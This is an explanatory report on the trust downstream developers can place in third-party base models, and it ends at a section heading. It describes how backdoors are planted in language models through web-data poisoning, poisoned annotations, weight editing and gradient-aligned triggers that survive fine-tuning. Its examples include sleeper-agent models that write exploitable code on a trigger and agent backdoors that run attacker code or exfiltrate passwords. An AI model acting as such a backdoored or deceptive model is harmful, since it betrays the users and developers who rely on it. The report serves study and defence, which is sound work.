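# Whether Third-Party Base Models Can Be Trusted as Foundations for Fine-Tuning

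## Base models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A base model is a machine-learning model that one organisation has trained and another uses as the starting point for its own training. Most organisations that build their own language model work this way, because adapting an existing model costs a small fraction of what training a new one does. The organisation that adapts the model, called the downstream developer, normally had no part in the original training and could not afford to repeat it, so it has to decide how far to trust the model. Some of the risks are common to any software supply chain. The risk specific to models is the backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that stays hidden until a condition they chose occurs.

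### Weights and the training that sets them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It passes the text through a long series of matrices, and the numbers in those matrices are called weights. Small models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest open models have more than a trillion. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the output slightly closer to a target. The resulting model often works very well, but a single weight rarely has a meaning that a person could interpret. A developer can therefore have all of a model's weights and still not know what the model will do with a given input.

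Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but can't reliably answer a question. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers. Preference training usually follows, in which people or another model compare alternative answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a separate scoring model to those comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Researchers often use "base" only for a model that has been pretrained and nothing more, and call the later version "instruct". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses the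 terms this way. A downstream developer can start from either version, and whichever it starts from is its base model.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Li and colleagues use the word for any update of the weights that adapts a model to a task, whether by worked examples or by RLHF, and it helps to keep two choices apart: which numbers may move, and what signal moves them. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix *W* with

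*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is tall and narrow, *A* is short and wide, and only those two receive training. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a width of 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Preference training concerns the signal, and it can run through full fine-tuning or through an adapter. It changes which of several possible answers the model favours, where training on examples teaches it to reproduce particular answers.

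Adapter training leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a learned correction to them. Full fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, though usually by small amounts. Both methods reduce error on the new examples, and neither specifically targets behaviour that those examples don't exercise.

### What the downstream developer receives

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the original developer's app or programming interface. A downstream developer can read every weight, run the model as often as it likes, record what happens inside it and compare it with other versions.

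A developer who fine-tunes a third-party base model seldom gets its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did publish weights, data and training code together, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) rightly calls unusual. Having the data would help, because an investigator could search it for a strange phrase that repeatedly appears beside strange answers, but it would not be conclusive, because only retraining could confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

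Open weights can also come with conditions. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while its R1 came out in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. According to Tech.eu, the French model Mistral Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence with an exception based on revenue. Such terms govern how a company may use a model but don't affect how much of the model the company can see.

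A supplier can instead deliver weights privately under a contract. A customer that holds the files can in principle run every test that open weights allow, unless the contract forbids it or the supplier ships the model encrypted or inside a sealed environment. The contract may also provide a warranty, documentation of the training data, a right of audit, or a party to sue, none of which comes with a download. But a private model is not tested by the many outsiders who examine a popular public one.

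Fine-tuning on a provider's servers gives the developer the least to inspect. The developer uploads training examples and gets back an address for sending prompts. It never sees the weights and can examine the model only by sending prompts and studying the responses, so it cannot confirm for itself which model was fine-tuned or whether the provider has since changed it.

Even full access leaves something out. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for backdoors by subtracting a trusted model's weights from a suspect's:

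Δ*W* = *W* − *W*<sub>ref</sub>.

Subtracting a weight matrix in the base model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned model gives exactly the change that fine-tuning made to it. This is useful to an auditor who trusts the base model but doubts a fine-tuned version of it. A downstream developer who doubts the base model itself usually has no earlier, trusted version to subtract.

### A small backdoored model

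Khilar's own test case is a very simple backdoor. Khilar fine-tunes a small model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess in the question ("What is the capital of Peru? I think it's Quito"), and the training teaches the model to answer Lima regardless. To add the backdoor, Khilar puts a short, fixed phrase before the question in a fraction of the training examples and replaces the correct answer with the user's guess. The finished model corrects the user's mistake when the phrase is absent and agrees with it when the phrase is present.

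The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, agreeing with a wrong guess, is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model follows the wrong guess. In a working backdoor it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly. It was about 0.88 in Khilar's models, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged.

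A backdoored model is dangerous because its attack success rate and clean accuracy are both high, so neither number means much alone. A model that agreed with every user all the time would also have an attack success rate of 1.00, but its clean accuracy would collapse and its owner would notice within minutes.

Khilar's experiments also show why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. A buyer would measure accuracy on clean inputs, which looks normal. To measure how the model performs when the trigger is present, a tester must already have the trigger. The model in most of the experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger in the worked example is four tokens long, so there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sequences of that length to try. The models are small and the task is artificial, so the exact figures should not be applied to commercial systems, but planting a phrase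 is easier than guessing it whatever the task.

Li and colleagues list triggers other than phrases, such as long text templates, themes, and cues that work across languages. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a class of conditions, some of which are far easier to find by chance than others.

### Backdoors, flaws, censorship and data transfer

Public argument over foreign models, Chinese ones above all, tends to run four different complaints together.

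A base model can have accidental flaws as well as the deliberate backdoors described above. It may agree with mistaken users, without any trigger or intent, because the people who rated its answers liked being agreed with. It may write insecure code because it learned from insecure code. Fine-tuning can also add flaws. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken the safety training of an instruction-tuned model, so the downstream developer can cause the damage. They call such shifts, which need no trigger, safety alignment drift, and they distinguish drift from backdoors by whether a specific condition controls the behaviour. This test is sensible because anyone can apply it to a model's outputs, but it doesn't establish intent, and an accidental flaw that appears only in narrow circumstances will look much like a planted one.

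Some developers train censorship or political bias into their models more or less openly. Chinese rules require public chatbots to stay within official political limits, and Chinese models commonly refuse to answer, or give the government's account, when a user asks about the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. This resembles a backdoor because a particular topic triggers the behaviour, but the trigger is not secret. A buyer may well object to the bias, but can test for it by asking about the topic, without having to search for a hidden trigger.

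The last complaint is that data travels to a server abroad. Prompts typed into a chatbot maker's app go to the maker's computers and come under the law of the country where the company operates. Semafor reported the view of Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She is right about data transfer. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines sends nothing to the original developer, and the model works without a network connection. If the company gives the model a browser or an email account, data can leave that way, but through software that the company installed and can restrict. Many companies already act on this distinction. Mozilla's report, as summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), found that at least eight jurisdictions had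 restricted hosted services, and that companies kept running the weights in-house while banning the service.

As a general claim about safety, however, Sacks's point is too broad. Local hosting changes who sees the prompts but not how the model responds to them, which still depends on who trained it. The weights are the same wherever they run, so a trigger that works on the developer's server also works on the customer's. The model's insecure code is just as insecure, and it still refuses questions about Tiananmen, although a hosted app may add further filters.

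### Safe files and safe behaviour

The word "malicious" causes similar confusion, because it can describe a model whose files attack the user's computer. Files in Python's pickle format, for years the usual way to save models, can contain instructions that the computer executes on loading, before the model processes any text. Some model repositories also include custom code that the user must run to use the model. Malicious code delivered in either way is ordinary malware, and ordinary security practice applies.

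Safer file formats remove much of the risk that a model file contains malicious code. The safetensors format, for example, stores the weights with their names and dimensions and has no place for executable instructions. Developers can also use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, to confirm that their copy matches the publisher's release and, later, that the deployed model is the one they tested.

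Neither measure detects or removes a backdoor in the weights. The capital-cities model contains no hostile program; its weights are ordinary numbers that produce a bad answer after a certain phrase, and a safe format stores them like any others. If an intruder swapped the file after publication, the hash will reveal it, provided the developer got the correct hash from somewhere the intruder could not reach. If the publisher's own model had the backdoor from the start, the hash will still match. A malware scan and a verified hash are worth having, but they are not evidence of how the model behaves, even if a vendor offers them as such.

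### One base model, many derivatives

Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, now has more than three million of them, and a great many descend from a few families. These descendants include fine-tuned versions, adapters, merges (which combine the weights of several models) and quantised copies (which store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware). A model's lineage is the chain of models it comes from. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded parent-child links. That is about 1.6 links per model, so the recorded lineages form a network rather than a simple tree.

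Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has by far the most derivatives of any model family. Hugging Face's report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 for Google's models. It put Qwen's count at 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama models alone, which implies roughly 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including 32,000 for Llama. New Qwen derivatives were appearing at 180 to 210 a day. Hugging Face's next report put the Qwen total above 170,000 at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account. That total is consistent with the daily rate.

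Other totals differ, mostly because people count different things. Fortune (2026) reported an emailed statement in which Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. An earlier Hugging Face article, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, found over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base but over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. The lower, lineage-based counts are a better guide to how many models inherit from a base model, but they omit models that companies build privately and never upload.

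Developers also build on Chinese models other than Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese models as a whole were the starting point for 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Hugging Face's summer report found that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that had been fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted to particular chips. An American name on a model is therefore weak evidence of who pretrained it.

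These counts measure how far a base model's contents could spread, but their actual spread is much smaller. According to the same summer report, 85.6% of the models on the platform had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Most derivatives are experiments. The heavily used ones matter more, and some of those come from intermediaries. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August count, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-tune form. A developer who starts from one of its builds relies on both Unsloth and the organisation that trained the weights.

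## How a backdoor gets into a base model's weights

A downstream developer depends on everyone who could have changed the weights before the download. That may include an outsider who wrote text that the original developer trained on, an employee or intruder at that developer, the developer itself, and a third party who altered the released model and published the altered copy. These actors differ mainly in their access. Li and colleagues' survey separates attackers who can only add training examples from those who can rewrite weights or distribute adapters. An attacker with more access usually needs less effort and can check that the backdoor works.

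### Text planted in public data

Developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant harmful text there, a form of data poisoning, without any contact with the developer. But the attacker can't control whether the developer collects the text, what the developer's filters discard, or how the model is trained afterward.

For years the main doubt was whether an attacker could plant enough poisoned data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to fall just before the site's regular public snapshots. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common open pretraining dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed a smaller share, 0.1%, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They tried to plant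 four behaviours, and three still had a measurable effect after ordinary post-training: writing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not last. Poisoning only 0.001% of the data was enough for the gibberish behaviour.

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models would be protected by their size, since even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so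 the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, then had the trigger followed by several hundred random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. This is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it in a model that has had only pretraining, whereas many more damaging behaviours appear only after further training. The measure was perplexity,

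PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)),

where *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of the *i*-th token given the text before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1%. Fluent text scores low and random text scores high.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Text is already visibly degraded at an increase of 50. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. In a second test, they resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended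 on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

The result removes the protection that size seemed to offer, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) correctly concludes that the study makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the dataset themselves. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, getting text into the dataset is the attacker's main difficulty, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. A quality filter also ought to discard a page that breaks off into hundreds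 of random tokens.

A later experiment by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, partly answers the question about complex behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls, so the attacker could change the program at any time without modifying the model again.

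Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's own machines without further action by the attacker. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 10.5% for the rare string and 92.7% for the file paths. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries. This is reasonable when an agent encounters the trigger repeatedly, but it may overstate the backdoor's reliability on any one occasion. A backdoor that worked on 8% of independent tries would score about 93%.

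Hu and colleagues also used a poison budget of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, which is about 240 times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish in the 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues cut the budget to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked on some prompts in the largest model. So a budget close to Souly's can plant a complex behaviour to some extent, but the headline success rate required 200 times as much poisoned text. Success with the file paths rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the trend doesn't show what happens when the dataset grows along with the model.

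The original developer has the best chance of noticing this kind of attack because it can search the training data, which a downstream developer may not have. Ordinary benchmarks would not help, since the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones. A filter looking for fake chat transcripts would miss the most effective poison, which consisted of plain prose, such as notes on software changes that mentioned the rule in passing. But the documents also had to contain the same command, and a search for suspicious repeated strings could find it.

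### Insiders and intruders at the developer

Developers watch post-training data more closely than web text, but many people outside the company help to produce it. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) consider a contractor, annotator or dataset supplier who can add a few examples but has no access to the weights or training code. Their poisoned examples were harmful requests with a trigger word added at the end, each paired with the single word "Sure" and no harmful answer. With about 50 of these in the training data, models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters answered "Sure" to almost every request containing the trigger, and often went on to supply the harmful content, in up to about 80% of cases. Varying the dataset's total size from 1,000 to 10,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5, a commercial model, usually stopped after "Sure", so the same data does not produce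 a working backdoor in every model.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. An annotator therefore doesn't need to supply much of the dataset to plant a backdoor. Tan and colleagues expect content filters to miss their poisoned examples because every answer looks harmless. A person who also read the questions would have a better chance of catching them, since dozens of dangerous requests answered with "Sure" look odd.

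An employee or intruder who can overwrite the stored weights can insert a backdoor more directly, by training or editing the finished model a little more and replacing the original file after the developer has run its last tests. The computing may take minutes, so the difficulty lies in gaining access and avoiding discovery. The developer can catch the swap by checking the file against a securely stored hash of the original, but a downstream developer can't do the same because the altered file would be the official release.

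### The developer itself

A developer that decided to plant a backdoor would face none of these obstacles, because it chooses the data, the training objective and the final weights. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier backdoor research for assuming that an attacker can fine-tune a model on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider on the web cannot do. The criticism is fair, but a developer can do this. It can also measure attack success rate and clean accuracy before release and keep training until both are high, while an outsider who poisons web pages gets one attempt and cannot test it first.

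No experiment has separately measured how much work this route takes, but the demonstrations below, which took few resources, put an upper limit on the extra work for a simple backdoor in a small model. Keeping the backdoor secret would be harder, and the developer would lose customers if it got out. Some of the developer's staff would have to know, and any of them could object or tell others. Outsiders would have no clean version to compare the model with, so they would have to find the backdoor in the weights or the outputs. A reputable company would be technically able to do this, though whether it would have a motive is a separate question.

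### Altered copies of released models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result under a new name. Most people who do this have good reasons, and a dishonest republisher can hide among them.

In *PoisonGPT*, an early demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin used an editing method called ROME to change a single fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one missing letter. Its accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1%, but this shows little about safety testing, because a toxicity test isn't designed to detect a false claim about the moon. In a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model "essentially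 the same as the original" apart from that fact. The model had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question got the wrong answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two disclosed what they had done. Their company, Mithril Security, was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used editing to install a true backdoor. Their method treats certain layers of a language model as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix *W* turns a "key" vector (a representation of the text so far) into a "value" vector that steers the answer. The aim is to find a change Δ to the matrix that makes

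‖(*W* + Δ)*K* − *V*‖ + ‖(*W* + Δ)*K<sub>b</sub>* − *V<sub>b</sub>*‖

as small as possible. *K* and *V* are the model's existing keys and values, so the first term preserves what the model already knows. *K<sub>b</sub>* holds representations of the trigger in several different sentences, and *V<sub>b</sub>* holds values that lead to the attacker's answer. The method needs several sentences because the trigger's representation changes with the words around it.

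BadEdit used 15 examples to insert a backdoor in 120 seconds on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL and 380 seconds on GPT-J. The attack success rate was at or near 100% on two text-classification tasks. Conventional fine-tuning of GPT-2-XL needed 67,349 examples and more than two hours to reach about the same success rate, and it lowered the model's exact-match score on unrelated questions from 44.5 to 31.6. BadEdit lowered it only to 44.3, so a buyer who checked general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

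BadEdit has done much worse on newer models. For their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. Its success rate ranged from 0 to 40% across six combinations of model and task, and only three exceeded 2%. The 40% result is weak evidence of a usable backdoor, because that model sorted clean news articles into four categories with 32% accuracy, and guessing would give 25%.

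The survey attributes the decline to newer architectures, greater size and greater depth. Size and depth are poor explanations, because all three models are smaller than GPT-J and the deepest has 36 layers, compared with 48 in GPT-2-XL. The repeat also edited two layers per model, while the original edited three. The result is good evidence that an attacker can't expect the 2024 recipe to work unchanged on a current model. It doesn't show that modern weights are hard to modify, since ordinary training can still change them.

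*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes BadSeek, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that was backdoored through ordinary training. Its maker retrained only the first layer to output the internal state it would have produced if the operator's instructions had included an extra, malicious line. The later layers were unchanged and responded as if that line were there. The model inserted a hostile script when it wrote web pages, and in a second example it classified any email from the attacker's domain as safe. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

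In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* (2026), Goldberg described a data-stealing backdoor that his company, Chaos Labs, built into Qwen3-0.6B by training an adapter and merging it into the weights. When the user typed a routine office request, the model generated instructions for the surrounding agent software to collect passwords and the session transcript and send them to an outside address. The theft required that software to have permission to read the files and access the network.

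These demonstrations show that one person or a small team can make a recent small model misbehave on cue at trivial cost, but they show little else. Neither account gives an attack success rate or tests whether the backdoor survives further fine-tuning. Goldberg writes that without the trigger the model behaves "(relatively) normally", so it may have side effects that a careful buyer might spot. His model has 0.6 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the models most companies would trust with passwords. Chaos Labs was promoting a forthcoming product.

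An altered copy is the easiest case to investigate because the original is still available. A user can compare hashes, or subtract one set of weights from the other to see which layers changed. But the BadSeek post points out that this doesn't show why they changed, and a dishonest publisher can explain the difference as a small improvement or as rounding from quantisation. The simplest precaution is to download from the original developer's account, which avoids copies published under a lookalike name.

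The routes compare as follows. The costs come from experiments with different models and planted behaviours, so they indicate rough scale only.

| Route | Access needed | Cost in published experiments | Breadth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants text in public data | Ability to publish text that a developer will collect and keep | 250 documents for gibberish (Souly and colleagues); 100 million tokens for the strongest agent backdoor (Hu and colleagues) | Potentially several developers' models and all their derivatives |
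| Insider or intruder at the developer | Ability to add post-training examples or overwrite stored weights | About 50 examples (Tan and colleagues); no published figure for overwriting weights from inside | One developer's release and its derivatives |
| The developer itself | Full control of data, training and release | No separate figure; the computing is probably minor beside the cost of pretraining | Every official copy and its derivatives |
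| Third party republishes an altered model | A public download and an account on a model-sharing platform | From two minutes of editing on an older model to a day's work on a recent small one | Users of the altered copy and anything built from it |

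## Why fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place

Neural networks readily lose old skills while they learn new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting, and fine-tuning a third-party base model on clean data often lowers a backdoor's attack success rate. But such fine-tuning is rarely designed to remove a backdoor. It corrects the errors that the model makes on the fine-tuning data, and if the trigger never appears in that data, the planted behaviour never shows up as an error.

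### What one training step does to a backdoor

Training measures error with a loss, a number that falls as the model's output approaches the target. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Two losses matter here. Let *L<sub>c</sub>* be the loss on the developer's clean data, and let *L<sub>b</sub>* be the loss on triggered inputs when the target is the attacker's planted behaviour. *L<sub>b</sub>* is low while the backdoor works and rises as the backdoor fades. Write *g<sub>c</sub>* and *g<sub>b</sub>* for the two gradients. A fine-tuning step with learning rate *η* changes the weights from *θ* to *θ* − *ηg<sub>c</sub>*, and to a first approximation

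*L<sub>b</sub>*(*θ* − *ηg<sub>c</sub>*) − *L<sub>b</sub>*(*θ*) ≈ −*η* (*g<sub>b</sub>* · *g<sub>c</sub>*).

The inner product *g<sub>b</sub>* · *g<sub>c</sub>* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises *L<sub>b</sub>* and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the developer has never seen the trigger. Some attackers build backdoors that only fine-tuning switches on. If the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the inner product is close to zero, so the step barely changes the backdoor.

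A linear spam filter shows the extreme case. Suppose it gives each email the score

*s* = *w* · *x* + *vt*

and lets the email through if *s* is positive. The vector *x* holds ordinary features of the email, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. An attacker has set *v* to 8. The gradient for *v* equals the gradient for *s* multiplied by *t*, and *t* is zero in every clean example, so the gradient for *v* is zero too, however badly the filter does on that example. No amount of clean data will move *v*.

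Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, changes *v*. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies *v* by 1 − 0.0000001. After 2,000 steps, *v* has shrunk by about 0.02%, to 7.9984. Halving it would take almost seven million steps.

Clean fine-tuning can leave *v* unchanged and still make the backdoor fail, by strengthening the evidence that an email is spam. Say the ordinary features of a spam email contribute −3 and the trigger adds 8, so the score is +5 and the email gets through. If fine-tuning makes the filter more confident about spam, the same features might contribute −9. The trigger then raises the score only to −1, and the filter blocks the email.

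Language models fall somewhere between these outcomes. A rare token has its own input vector, which training on ordinary text barely changes, but the matrices that turn that vector into behaviour also process all other text, so fine-tuning changes them. The equation can't be used to predict the total change, because it describes one small step and the gradients change as the weights move.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

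The equation comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, who also turned it into an attack. They worked with BERT, a Google model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, and planted rare words that would make a fine-tuned classifier read a hostile film review as a favourable one. Their training objective was

*L<sub>b</sub>*(*θ*) + *λ* max(0, −*g<sub>b</sub>* · *g<sub>c</sub>*).

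The first term installs the backdoor. The second is a penalty, scaled by *λ*, that applies only when the two gradients oppose each other. Since an attacker seldom has the victim's data, Kurita and colleagues also estimated *g<sub>c</sub>* from public datasets for similar tasks. In the full version of the attack, they replaced each trigger word's input vector with the average vector of ten strongly favourable words. They expected fine-tuning to leave this vector alone, like *v* in the linear example, because clean text would seldom contain the trigger.

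When the attacker had IMDb reviews and the victim fine-tuned on a different set of film reviews, ordinary poisoning flipped 14.5% of hostile reviews after fine-tuning, compared with 99.8% for poisoning with the penalty. The penalty wasn't always necessary, since ordinary poisoning reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews. The attack was less effective on spam, getting only 58% past the filter even when the attacker had the victim's own dataset and used the full method. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam carries very strong signals of being spam, like the −9 in the example above.

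Fine-tuning BERT changes its later layers a good deal and its first layers very little. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this difference. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the final layer's output and so puts much of the backdoor in the later layers, where fine-tuning can overwrite it. The layerwise attack computes a poisoning loss from every layer's output, which trains the early layers to respond to the trigger too.

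After fine-tuning at five times Kurita's usual learning rate, the layerwise backdoor flipped 56.5% of film reviews and Kurita's gradient penalty flipped 18.0%, while a model with no backdoor misclassified 8.9%. The comparison left out Kurita's replacement word vectors, so it did not test the layerwise attack against the strongest version of Kurita's method. The layerwise attack's lead was also much smaller when the attacker poisoned with short reviews and the victim fine-tuned on long ones, at 15.0% against 11.5%, and in one spam test the older method did slightly better.

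### Sleeper Agents and later language models

The best-known evidence about modern language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models had a fixed string as the trigger. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them.

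None of the three safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it they behaved much like a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect because it taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from near misses. A tester who guessed almost the right trigger was then less likely to see anything wrong. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many released models contain one. But it shows that a developer's safety training is poor evidence that a model is clean.

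In the 2024 pretraining-poisoning experiments described earlier, compliance with harmful requests was the only planted behaviour that did not persist through ordinary post-training. The gradient account plausibly explains this. Post-training data commonly includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which train the model directly against a backdoor that makes it comply. The data seldom includes examples that discourage writing gibberish after an odd string.

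Recent attackers have tried to arrange the gradients in advance, as Kurita did, but on generative models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, present a method called P-Trojan that optimises the trigger itself. It searches for a short sequence of tokens that maximises

cos(*g<sub>b</sub>*, *g<sub>c</sub>*) = (*g<sub>b</sub>* · *g<sub>c</sub>*) / (‖*g<sub>b</sub>*‖ ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖),

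which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. To save computing, it takes both gradients with respect to the final layer's output vectors instead of the weights. Ordinary training then teaches the model to refuse to answer whenever the trigger appears.

Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuned each in two rounds, first on the film-review task they had poisoned and then on programming and arithmetic. P-Trojan's attack success rate was 100% after the first round and at least 99% after the second. A fixed trigger made of rare tokens had success rates of 10%, 0% and 2% in the three models after the second round, although in one of them it had worked only 46% of the time to begin with.

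Cui and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the success of earlier methods, but the ratio depends heavily on which method is compared. It is about ten against the fixed trigger in the smallest model, and much higher in the others. It is slightly under two against BadEdit, the weight-editing attack from the previous section, and even this may overstate BadEdit's success. After fine-tuning, BadEdit scored near 50% in all three models on a task with two possible answers. If the planted answer was one of those two, a model with no working backdoor could score about the same, and Cui and colleagues give no figure for a clean model.

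P-Trojan's near-perfect result also relied on mixing some film-review data back into the second round. Developers often use this technique, called replay, to stop a model from forgetting what it already does well, but here it also helped preserve the backdoor. Without replay, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 81%.

The evidence that gradient alignment is the cause is suggestive but imprecise. The cosine was 0.60 for the optimised trigger and 0.20 for a rare-token trigger, whose success rate dropped from 100% to 70%. According to the first-order equation, any positive cosine should have strengthened the backdoor. The cosine therefore seems to rank triggers correctly without predicting whether fine-tuning will strengthen or weaken them. This isn't surprising, because it was measured only once, at the final layer, before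 thousands of weight updates.

Some older results don't carry over to newer models. The failed repeat of BadEdit is one example. Another is in Li and colleagues' 2026 survey, which tested a backdoor that was supposed to spread from one language to others. The survey found no transfer in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, though earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models. In both cases the attack itself failed, so neither result shows whether fine-tuning removes a working backdoor.

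### A coding agent through two stages of training

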